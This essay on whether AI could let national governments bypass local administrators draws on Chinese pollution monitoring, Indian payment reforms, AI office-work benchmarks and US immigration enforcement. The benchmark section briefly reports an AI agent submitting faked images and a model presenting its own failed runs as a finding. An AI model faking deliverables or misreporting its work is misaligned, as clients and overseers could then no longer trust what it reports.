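All four cases needed legislation, and most took a long time. SSI was the fastest American takeover, at fourteen months, and it went to an agency that already had offices across the country. HealthCare.gov opened three and a half years after the ACA became law. Bolsa Família expanded in about three years, but it built on eight years of earlier schemes. AI might speed up software development, but it would do less to speed up legislation or negotiations over records.

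The cases also suggest that national governments often lack records, authority or political support more than they lack labour. The FBI had examiners who could review gun purchases but lacked the records to do it well. In Medicaid, the national government lacked authority. Labour was a greater constraint in the disability reviews of the 1980s, because national staff could not quickly replace the state agencies' examiners. It was also part of the problem in Argentina. A national agency with enough AI to register and check families itself would not have needed the mayors, and the provinces' hold over the mayors would have mattered less, but Kirchner would still have needed the governors' political support.

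A few cases cannot show how often takeovers succeed. Officials sometimes drop an idea because they expect the states to defeat it, and those dropped ideas leave little trace. The recorded cases may therefore make takeovers look easier than they are. Most of the American states also had little reason to fight, since SSI relieved them of costs and HealthCare.gov did a job that many of them did not want. A president who tried to take over work that states wanted to keep could expect more lawsuits and less help transferring records.

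It is also hard to tell how much each difference between Brazil and Argentina mattered, because the three Fenwick identifies (municipal autonomy, party politics and budget rules) all favoured the president in Brazil and the governors in Argentina. *Avoiding Governors*, Fenwick's later book with the same title as the 2009 article, concludes that institutions and politics matter more than a programme's technical design. But the two programmes had similar designs, so comparing them reveals little about what a much more capable technology would have done.

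## Field studies of technology that replaces or checks local officials

Economists studying China and India have isolated the effect of technology better than a comparison of Brazil and Argentina can, because they compared otherwise similar places that received a new system at different times. Most treat the question as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a national ministry, gives work to an agent, such as a city office, whose interests differ from its own. Since the principal cannot watch everything the agent does, the agent can neglect the work, steal, or send back false reports.

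### Automatic pollution monitors in China

China's national government judges city leaders partly on air quality, and for years it relied on those leaders' own staff to report it. City environment offices collected readings from monitoring stations and sent them to the ministry, which did not check them, so an office could leave out the smoggiest hours or report a lower number. From 2012 to 2014 the government connected the stations to a network that sends readings to the ministry in real time and raises an alert when readings from neighbouring stations conflict.

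Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, tested whether cities had been underreporting air pollution. They used 654 regression discontinuity designs, one for each station in their sample of 123 cities. For each station, they estimated the trends in readings before and after it joined the network, and measured the gap between them on the joining date. If the earlier reports were honest, the two trends should roughly meet. A sudden rise suggests that the reporting changed, since there is no reason to expect the air to have become more polluted that day.

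Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average level after automation. Over the following year, reported levels stayed roughly 24 to 32 percent higher than in cities that had not yet joined.

Winter smog seems unlikely to explain the jump in reported PM10, even though 84 of the cities joined on one of two deadlines at the start of January. Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for season and weather, and satellite measurements of haze showed no jump at the same point. The PM10 instruments had not changed either. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. PM10 nearly always determined a city's official pollution index, so officials had little to gain from falsifying the other two.

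The size of the underreporting is less certain than its existence. Forty-nine cities published no PM10 readings for more than two months before they joined. Of the 74 with fuller records, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and jumps tended to be larger in poorer and more polluted cities. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports an average jump across individual cities of 28.2 micrograms, or about 17 if the more precise estimates get more weight.

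Even the lower figure is a large effect for automating one clerical step. The network used sensors and statistical checks that predate today's AI, and it replaced very little of the work of city environment offices, whose staff still decided which factories to inspect.

### How city officials adapted

City officials soon used that remaining discretion. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used nationwide satellite estimates of fine-particle pollution, including in places far from any station. Before automation, pollution followed similar trends near the stations and farther away. Afterwards, the air within 3 kilometres of a station became 3.2 percent cleaner relative to areas farther away, while the effect on cities as a whole was too small to distinguish from zero.

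The ministry scored each city on the average reading from its monitoring stations, so the easiest way to improve the score was to clean the air around them. Yang and colleagues found 121 official documents from 72 cities that set out special measures near monitors, such as limits on coal, dust control and traffic restrictions. Satellite heat readings also suggest that industrial activity became about 10 percent less likely near the stations. The effect was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before, and in those whose leaders had better prospects of promotion.

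Automation therefore took away officials' discretion over what to report but not over where to enforce the rules. Similarly, if a national system automatically checked every food-aid payment for errors, a county could improve its score by demanding more documents and turning away complicated claims. The programme would get worse even though the national government's figures were accurate. To prevent this, the government would also have to check refused claims, much as China's ministry would have to measure the air between its stations.

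The automatic stations still needed people to look after them, and at first those people worked for the cities. Some sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low. In 2016 the ministry moved the work from the cities to six private firms. It lacked the staff to run the network of nearly 1,500 stations itself.

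The ministry tried to keep the firms independent by paying them directly and giving each one cities scattered across several provinces. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that cities got around this by buying other services from the firm that ran their stations. In 2015, a city had a 12.5 percent chance of signing a contract with any one of these firms in a given quarter. After the change, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm that monitored the city than for the other five. Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite readings did not change. Penalties for air pollution also became less common among factories within 15 kilometres of a station.

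Fisman and colleagues estimate that these deals undid between 65 and 130 percent of the improvement from outsourcing in the cities that made them. The estimate is rough, and nobody observed a city official and a firm striking a bargain. Cities also chose whether to sign the contracts, and more polluted cities signed more often. But the increase came entirely from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, which is hard to explain if officials and firms were not colluding.

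AI might make this kind of collusion easier to catch, because a central system could constantly compare station readings with satellite data. It could also reduce the need for outside firms if robots could maintain the equipment. In 2016, though, the ministry was constrained by a shortage of national staff, which supports the premise that labour is scarce. It solved the shortage by contracting the work out, but this gave it a new agent with its own interests.

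The pollution studies are of limited use for understanding American governors because China is not a federation. A Chinese city leader depends on higher officials for promotion, so an accurate pollution reading can damage a career, whereas an American governor answers to state voters. A national system that exposed every mistake in Ohio's food-aid programme would give the president evidence, but the president would still need a lawful penalty, or the threat of one, to make the state change.

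### Two payment reforms in India

India is a federation, and its largest jobs programme depends on local officials much as American food aid does. The Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme promises every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. The national government supplies most of the money, states pass it on, and village councils organize the work. Officials have stolen from the scheme by claiming wages for nonexistent "ghost workers" or for real villagers who did no work.

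In Bihar, village councils used to receive money in advance. When it ran out, a council sent a request for more to the block (a group of villages), which passed it to the district for approval. Refilling an account took about three months, and the council supplied the workers' names only later. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) studied a reform that removed the block and district from this process. A village official entered each worker's name and wages in a database, which triggered an automatic transfer from the state's account.

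A reform in Andhra Pradesh changed the last step, when workers collect their pay. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, studied the state's "Smartcards", which stored a person's fingerprints and bank details. Workers had previously gone to a post office, often some distance away, and many let a local official handle their account. With the cards, a woman from the village hired through a bank's contractor scanned the worker's finger and handed over the cash. The state also used the cards for pensions.

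Both research teams worked with the state government to choose at random which areas got the new system first.

| | Bihar | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2012 to March 2013 | 2010 to 2012 |
| Areas compared | 69 blocks with the reform, 126 without | 112 subdistricts with the reform, 45 without |
| Population covered | 33 million | 19 million |
| Use of the new system | 60 percent of village councils by the end | About half of payments after two years |
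| Government spending | Fell by 24 percent | No significant change |
| Money reaching workers | No clear change | Rose by 24 percent |
| Speed of payment | Delays grew by 38 percent in official records | Workers got their pay 6 to 10 days sooner |

A fall in spending could mean less theft or less work for poor people. To tell the difference in Bihar, Banerjee and colleagues surveyed 9,670 households and found no sign that people were working less. Few of those households had worked on the scheme, so the survey alone is imprecise, but two other sources also suggested less theft. The researchers matched the names of supposed workers with a census and estimated that the reform had reduced the number of ghost workers by 5 percent. Local officials also had to declare their personal wealth, and by the following year the median was about 14 percent lower in the reformed areas.

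In Andhra Pradesh, the share of jobs-scheme money that went missing fell from about 31 percent to 18 percent. This estimate is less precise than the finding that workers received more money, because it relies on an adjustment for households with several job cards. The new system cost the government about $4 million a year for the jobs scheme in the study area, and Muralidharan and colleagues estimated the reduction in theft at $38.5 million.

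The researchers also tried to separate the effect of the fingerprint technology from that of the new payment staff. In villages that had switched, people without a card were paid as promptly as people with one, so moving the work to banks and village agents probably explains why payments became faster. Theft fell only among people who had cards. This suggests that fingerprint checks were important for stopping fraud, although the comparison was not random, because more active workers were more likely to sign up. The state never banned payments without a card, partly for political reasons, and the reform did little to remove ghost workers from the lists.

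### How Indian officials resisted

Before the Bihar experiment, the state had told district officials to top up any village account that fell below 100,000 rupees. They mostly ignored the instruction and kept bargaining over each request, which was easy to excuse because the system was always slow. Once the software sent money without them, they could no longer delay it.

The officials then lobbied the state government, which abruptly stopped the trial after seven months. The household survey was not finished, and the only figures available showed that spending had fallen and payments were late, so district officials could argue that the reform was wrecking the programme. Officials in Andhra Pradesh used similar tactics. They tried to influence who became a payment agent, and they passed on far more bad stories about the cards than good ones. The state nearly scrapped the project in 2013.

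Independent surveys helped save both reforms. Andhra Pradesh kept its cards partly because of the researchers' results and evidence that about nine in ten users preferred the cards. India's rural development ministry used the full Bihar findings to argue for a national version in 2015. As that system spread, spending on wages fell by 19 percent and stayed lower for several years. The national evidence covers only spending, so it cannot by itself show how much of the reduction came from less theft.

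These episodes suggest that local officials have leverage not covered by the labour argument. They are often their superiors' main source of information about whether a reform is working, even when it threatens their own jobs. A national government that relied on their accounts might abandon an AI system that worked.

Both experiments left the officials in place. Someone in the village still had to organize the work, record who turned up and enter the names. In Bihar this extra data entry caused some of the delay in paying workers, because many village officials lacked a suitable computer and had to travel to the block office. AI could reduce this data entry by reading handwritten attendance sheets, but it could not tell from the sheets alone whether the people listed had been there.

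In both states, the state government was also supervising its own subordinates. Bihar's government could start and end the reform. The national government had power over Bihar because it supplied money, and an electronic record gave it a clear reason to withhold that money. In September 2012 it stopped sending funds for the scheme because the state's records of past spending were incomplete, and it resumed in December after Bihar had filled the gaps.

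### AI as the supervisor

National agencies in China have since added AI to this kind of monitoring. The environment ministry made nearly 40 percent fewer on-site checks in 2025, and the share of checks that found a problem rose by 10 to 25 percentage points, according to Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026). Officials credited 204,000 remote inspections, which used satellites, AI and other data. China Daily, a state newspaper, reports that the water ministry dealt with 42,000 illegal encroachments on waterways in one year and found 60 percent of them through satellite images. The ministry is also using AI more to recognize violations in images.

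These are the ministries' own figures, and a higher success rate does not necessarily mean that inspectors catch more offenders. If inspectors used to find problems at 30 of 100 sites and now find them at 27 of 60, their success rate has risen from 30 to 45 percent, but they catch three fewer offenders. The figures are better evidence that AI saves labour, since the inspectors in this example find almost as many problems with far fewer visits. They do not show whether local officials lost any discretion over what happened to the offenders.

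*From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) gives more detail about how AI can change officials' behaviour, although the supervisor in this case is Beijing's city government. It examines a telephone hotline for complaints about problems such as blocked drains. Before a 2019 reform, offices could pass a complaint back and forth for weeks. Now AI sorts each complaint and sends it to the office responsible. The city ranks offices every month by how quickly they respond, how many problems they solve and how satisfied residents are, and the results affect officials' careers. The time to resolve a complaint fell from weeks to days.

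The hotline lets residents report on officials directly, so it could weaken the control over information that helped officials in Bihar. But Li and colleagues give most of the credit to the Communist Party's decision to make complaints a political priority, which they say AI made enforceable. Their study has no comparison city that introduced the software without the political pressure, so it cannot separate their effects. They also warn that officials have a strong incentive to manipulate the scores.

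Closer monitoring can also make a superior too confident. Chen (2025), in *Digital Centralization and Autocracy*, tested this with more than 2,000 Chinese public officials in a simulated dispute over farmland. Local governments in China must keep a minimum area under cultivation. A satellite can detect that nobody is farming a plot, but the plot may have become unsuitable for crops, and local officials may have replaced it with another. Chen gave satellite images of the land to a random selection of the officials playing the superior, and those officials were more likely to issue strict orders than the ones without images.

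Officials playing the subordinate could report the real situation, carry out the order anyway or deceive the superior. Those who knew the superior was using satellite data were at first more inclined to tell the truth, but they increasingly chose deception after the superior rejected their explanations. Ordinary citizens who played the same roles behaved much like the officials. The rejections were part of the experiment, so the results don't show how often real superiors refuse to listen. Chen also registered the study only after it had ended.

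The danger probably grows as the technology improves. A ministry that knows its data are poor has a reason to ask local officials what is happening. A ministry with an AI system that is right 95 percent of the time may stop asking, and officials who know about the system's errors then have little reason to report them. *New development principal–agent issues when governments embrace AI* (2026) adds that an AI system can itself become an agent whose work the government cannot fully see. A national executive might then need local officials to check the AI system it adopted to monitor them.

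## Tests of how much administrative work AI can do

If a central AI system rarely made mistakes, a national executive would need less help from local officials to check its work. Companies and research groups often test AI models, but seldom on government work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark (a standard test) that leaves out government because they expect the strongest models to matter more in fields such as chip design and finance. Estimates of what AI could do in a welfare or tax office therefore rely mostly on tests of private-sector office work.

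### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best general test of office work, because it uses jobs that freelancers did for money. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the necessary files and the freelancer's finished work. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little human direction, gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. A project counts as automated only if the agent's version is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

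In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 16.1 percent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November a newer version, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company's Claude Opus 5.5 completed 21.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 20.8 percent.

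Better models probably explain most of this rise, but the July agents also had more help. A second agent checked the first one's work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and the other new models up to $50. A government could use the same methods, so the scores are still a fair guide to what it could buy.

The July tests also compared AI evaluators with human ones, and the AI evaluators overrated one AI model's success almost threefold and another's about two and a half times. In one 3D-modelling project, an agent had submitted faked images, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D model. Newer AI evaluators may be better, but a ministry that used one AI system to approve another's decisions would still need people to recheck a sample.

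The 41.3 percent figure could be too high for a county welfare office, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work and projects that required contact with people, which make up much of a caseworker's or police officer's day. But it may also be too low, since the index includes work such as animation that no welfare office needs, and most of the projects are much larger than a food-aid claim.

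### Everyday office tasks

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work from their employer, the research group Epoch AI. The test covered six models and eleven tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard in a November follow-up that included those two newer models.

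One of the mistakes would be serious in a benefits office. GPT-6 Astra set a limit in an experiment so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was studying. A system that made the same mistake when processing food aid applications might treat a failed search of the wage records as proof that an applicant had no earnings.

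Epoch's test is small, and planning research is harder than most clerical work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Public offices may also adopt AI one routine step at a time.

Reading documents is a large part of that routine. In September, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published results from a benchmark of 100 professional documents averaging 46 pages. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 33.2 percent, but a task counts only if the answer meets every criterion. There are nearly 13 criteria per document, and a model that met each one 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 only about a third of the time. Deciding a food-aid claim involves fewer pages, but it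 also requires several correct findings in a row.

An agency's AI would also have to work with old computer systems, often by clicking through the same screens as the staff. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and update customer records. It scored 72.6 percent on a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. That is slow for a single claim, but an agency could run thousands of copies at once.

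Scores also depend on how the tester counts partial success. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model 69 percent on its own version, which measures the share of each task's objectives that a model completes. For a payment file, stricter scoring is usually the better guide, because a household listed with the right address but the wrong amount still gets the wrong payment.

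### Long tasks and reliable tasks

The research organization METR measures AI models by their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

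The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same error applied to the newest estimate, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

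Long time horizons matter less for public administration than reliability on short tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most benefits work is like this. A county needs the same hour of work done correctly for thousands of households, so a 50 percent success rate is of little use. A benefits agency would most want to know the time horizon for a 99 percent success rate. METR publishes horizons for 50 and 80 percent but not for 99 percent, because measuring that accurately would take many more tasks.

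An average success rate can also obscure which tasks a model does reliably. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours. It always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agency could tell in advance which cases the model would always get right, it could automate those and leave the others to staff. But someone would have to sort the cases correctly, even as claimants' circumstances changed.

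METR's tasks are also better defined than most real work, with complete instructions and answers that software can check. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that need more judgment, such as designing a new AI test. METR staff did not find any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models still came much closer to an acceptable standard than those of a year earlier. In benefits work, calculating a payment resembles the checkable tasks, while deciding whether a brother who sleeps on the sofa belongs to the household is closer to the judgment tasks.

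### What a model does when it does not know

Caseworkers often lack a piece of information, and a good one asks for it. AI models sometimes give a confident wrong answer instead. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread, because it leaves out every question that the model answers correctly:

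Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, answering 79 percent of the questions correctly. It also had the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 12 percent of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was much higher, about 57 percent, because that rate is the share of wrong answers among only the 21 percent of questions it did not answer correctly. Reading it as an overall error rate would overstate the model's errors almost fivefold.

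Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had rates of only 4 percent at some settings. A model like that could suit a benefits office better than one that answers more questions correctly but guesses at the rest, because it would pass doubtful cases to a person. Staff would then have more cases to handle.

Different tests give very different hallucination rates for the same model. Artificial Analysis found a rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for its predecessor. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement first put Astra's rate at 4.2 percent and, a few hours later, at 2 percent. None of these figures measures how often a model would decide claims wrongly. An agency would supply the rules and the applicant's records, so the model would rely less on its memory than it does in the Artificial Analysis test.

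### Trials inside public bodies

Governments have mostly tested AI as an assistant for their staff. In late 2024 the UK Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in twelve public bodies for three months. Its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), found that users thought they had saved an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6 percent of a working day, equivalent to six extra people in an office of 100. In a Pennsylvania trial, 175 state employees estimated that they saved an average of 95 minutes on days when they used ChatGPT. Both figures depend on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

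The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of the country's welfare benefits, compared staff who had Copilot with staff who did not. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. This design is more convincing, but it still relied on surveys, and people who are keen on a new tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

The Department for Business and Trade also watched some of its staff do set tasks. Those with Copilot summarized reports faster and better than those without it, but analyzed spreadsheets more slowly and with more mistakes. In a survey, 22 percent of respondents said they had noticed false information in Copilot's output. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

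The best measurements for call centres come from a private company. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a software firm that introduced an AI assistant to different teams at different times. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and new and less skilled workers gained the most. The output figures come from company records, so this result is stronger than any of the government surveys. However, callers to a benefits office often have problems that staff cannot solve without changing a legal decision.

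All these systems are much weaker than the models of late 2026, so the time savings are probably out of date. The trials also measured how much AI helped staff, but bypassing a county office would require software that could handle cases without staff.

Even if such a system worked, the public might not accept it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the UK short descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions of efficient AI raised trust in government but made people feel less in control. Descriptions in which officials could not understand, reverse or challenge what the AI did sharply reduced both. The experiment measured reactions to written scenarios, and someone who lost a payment would probably react more strongly.

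### Driverless cars, drones and police robots

Driverless cars are the most widely used robots that work among the public. The leading American operator, Waymo, gives more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, in the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

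On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars continued to run on city streets.

A machine can be much safer than people over millions of ordinary miles and still mishandle a rare scene in which an officer's signals override the usual rules. Police work consists largely of such scenes, so Waymo's safety record is weak evidence that a robot could make arrests. It is better evidence that AI could handle transport, such as moving people between a jail and a detention centre in a driverless van, although guards would still have to travel with them.

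Police already use drones to look at a scene before officers get there. Chula Vista, California, began doing this in 2018, and other departments have followed. The video sometimes shows that no officer needs to come. A drone can also follow a suspect, but it cannot search a person, calm an argument or put someone in a cell.

Ground robots have achieved less. New York's police tried a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023, but officers had to accompany it, and the police withdrew it after a few months. AI control of robots has improved since then. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics test, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. But that test is a computer simulation, where nobody resists and failures harm no one.

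### Which steps AI could take over

The table grades the main steps in tax collection, benefits, policing and elections. "Now" means that existing software or AI can do most of the step while people handle exceptions. "Soon" means that AI comes close but makes too many mistakes or has not been well tested on that kind of work. "Presence" and "authority" mark steps where a better model would not remove the main obstacle. No benchmark measures these steps directly, so the grades are judgments.

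| Function | Step | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Matching wage reports with tax returns | Now | Ordinary software has done this for years |
| Tax | Answering common questions | Now | The rules are written down, and staff can take the difficult calls |
| Tax | Auditing a complicated business | Soon | Models still miss details in long documents |
| Tax | Issuing a binding tax assessment | Authority | In Germany and Switzerland, most of this power belongs to states or cantons |
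| Benefits | Reading pay slips and entering the details | Now | The documents are short, and software can check the totals |
| Benefits | Calculating the payment | Now | This is arithmetic once the facts are known |
| Benefits | Interviewing the applicant | Soon | AI can hold the conversation, but the main work tests exclude human contact |
| Benefits | Rechecking decisions for errors | Soon | Nobody has measured accuracy at the level required |
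| Benefits | Approving a food-aid claim | Authority | US law requires state or county staff |
| Policing | Searching records for a person's likely address | Now | Agencies already use such tools, including ICE's targeting software |
| Policing | Watching a street or following a car | Soon | Drones can do it, but people usually supervise them |
| Policing | Arresting someone or handing over a prisoner | Presence and authority | An officer has to take custody, and a jail can refuse a request |
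| Elections | Comparing voter records to find duplicates | Now | Matching is easy, though a match may be wrong |
| Elections | Removing a voter from the roll | Authority | State officials decide under state and national law |
| Elections | Running a polling station | Presence | Staff set up equipment, help voters and guard ballots |
| Elections | Certifying the result | Authority | The law names the officials who must do it |

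The steps that AI can do now mostly involve finding, sorting and calculating. The later steps, in which an official makes a binding decision or physically takes hold of a person, are harder to transfer. A legislature can change who has the authority to decide with one vote, but tasks that require physical presence need either staff or much better robots. If Congress let a national office certify food-aid claims, most of the steps in that programme would be open to AI. A similar law would do much less for polling stations, where much of the work requires physical presence.

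The "soon" grades could change quickly. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose by a factor of two and a half between July and November 2026, so AI's failure on a test in the spring is weak evidence of what it will be able to do next year. Even a perfect score would not affect the steps graded "authority".

Automating a step graded "now" does not always weaken a state government. Better matching software would not reduce American governors' leverage, since the IRS already collects federal income tax without them. In Germany, it would help the national finance ministry monitor state tax offices.

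### What a one percent error rate would mean for food aid

Even a very accurate system would make many mistakes across a national programme. The US Department of Agriculture counted an average of about 22.2 million households on food aid each month in fiscal 2024. A system that decided 1 percent of those cases wrongly would affect 222,000 households, or roughly 417,000 people. Participation has fallen since Congress tightened the rules in 2025, and at that error rate each million fewer households would mean 10,000 fewer errors.

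State caseworkers make mistakes too. The department's payment error rate for fiscal 2024 was 10.9 percent. This rate adds overpayments and underpayments together as a share of benefit money, not of cases, and it leaves out people whom states wrongly turned away. A central system with a 1 percent error rate would probably still be an improvement on average.

A central system would repeat its mistakes everywhere, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with one faulty calculation, whereas caseworkers in different counties rarely misread the same rule in the same way. A central error is easier to correct once someone finds it, but it may affect thousands of families first.

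The price of the AI would hardly matter. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million it writes. A review that required it to read 200,000 tokens and write 20,000 would cost $2.40. Reviewing all 22.2 million cases twice a year would cost about $107 million, in a programme that pays out more than $90 billion. A national government could afford the reviews even if they cost ten times as much.

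Another difficulty with using AI to monitor counties is that a larger share of its flags would be mistakes as the counties improved. Suppose that 5 percent of the counties' decisions are wrong, and that the system catches 90 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the correct ones. It would flag about 1.2 million cases, and about one flag in six would be a mistake. If the counties improved until only 1 percent of their decisions were wrong, the same system would flag about 420,000 cases, and more than half of those flags would be mistakes. A county fined for each flag would then avoid more fines by copying the system's answers than by deciding its cases correctly.

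## Immigration enforcement with and without local police

Immigration enforcement is the closest real test of whether the national government can bypass state and local administrators. A national system already checks the fingerprints of people whom local police book into jail, while one that rechecks every food-aid decision is still hypothetical. ICE can legally arrest people anywhere in the country, so a state that refuses to help can withhold only practical resources, such as officers, records and jail space. The national government has spent nearly two decades looking for ways to get these resources without the states' consent.

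### How a fingerprint reaches ICE

ICE started Secure Communities in Harris County, Texas, in October 2008, after Congress gave it $200 million to find and remove deportable people with criminal convictions. Ramlogan (2010), in *Secure Communities*, a legal memo for ICE's managers, described the route that each fingerprint took:

1. Police book someone into jail and send the person's fingerprints to a state office, which forwards them to the FBI for a criminal-history check.
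2. The FBI's system passes the fingerprints to a database at DHS, ICE's parent department.
3. If they match a record there, the FBI's system sends a query to an ICE support centre.
4. The centre searches immigration and police databases and makes a first judgment about the person's immigration status.
5. The centre sends the result to the local ICE office, which decides whether to act. The jail can also receive a copy if the state's computers allow it.

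Fingerprint matching of this kind is much older than today's AI. It can miss people who crossed the border unnoticed, because DHS may not have their fingerprints.

Because of this route, the states that tried to leave could not do so without losing the FBI checks that police use to learn of warrants from other states. Some states, including California, also had laws requiring police to send the fingerprints.

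ICE was slow to explain this. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Communication Regarding Participation in Secure Communities* (2012) found that ICE had changed its definition of participation five times in the year to August 2010, but found no evidence of deliberate deception. When ICE cancelled its agreements with the states in August 2011, it argued that one federal agency doesn't need a state's permission to pass data to another.

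Ramlogan also argued that ICE could make participation compulsory, and read *Printz* as settling the question about information, which the majority had left open. But ICE hardly needed this argument while states voluntarily sent fingerprints for their own purposes.

### Why ICE still needed the jail

After ICE learns that someone is in a county jail, it still has to take that person into custody. It usually sends the jail a detainer, which asks the jail to hold the person for up to 48 hours after they would otherwise go free, or to tell ICE when they will be released. Secure Communities gave ICE the information about who was in jail without the state's consent, so local officials could now refuse to cooperate mainly by declining detainers.

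Two court cases in 2014 encouraged them to do so. In a case about a US citizen held by a Pennsylvania county, a federal appeals court ruled that detainers are only requests. A federal judge in Oregon then found that a county had violated a woman's constitutional rights by holding her on one. A sheriff who honoured a detainer could now lose a lawsuit over it. Judges still treat detainers as voluntary, according to Stateline's *Sanctuary policies are keeping prisoners in local jails away from ICE*.

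ICE can get around a local refusal to cooperate, but doing so takes more work. The New York Times' *Trump blasts 'sanctuary' states, but many still aid deportations* notes that many states forbid jails to tell ICE when someone will leave, although release dates are available online. ICE can look up the date and wait outside, but officers must be there at the right time. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kang-Brown, 2025) describes how the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles set up a unit to charge people in local jails with immigration crimes, such as returning after deportation. Jails honour a criminal warrant signed by a judge, but each warrant requires a prosecutor to build a case, and many people ICE wants to deport have committed no such crime.

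Local agencies that want to do more than answer detainers can sign a 287(g) agreement, named after a section of immigration law, to let their officers do some of ICE's work. Two of the three versions operate inside jails, where local officers check prisoners' immigration status or serve ICE's warrants. The third, the Task Force Model, lets officers on ordinary patrol question and arrest people over their immigration status.

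### Arrests outside the jails

For years ICE relied on jails because it had too few officers to work without them. Fortune (2024) reported that ICE's enforcement branch had stayed at around 6,000 officers for a decade while its caseload roughly quadrupled to 7.6 million. ICE mostly made custodial arrests, in which it takes custody of someone already in a jail or prison. An ICE arrest anywhere else is called a street arrest, though many of these happen indoors.

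*One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration* (Blair and Hausman, 2026) compares January 2026 with the average month in the second half of 2024, using individual records that researchers obtained through a lawsuit. Arrests leading to detention rose by a factor of 4.4. Custodial arrests roughly doubled, while street arrests rose elevenfold. These ratios imply that street arrests grew from about a quarter of the total to about two-thirds.

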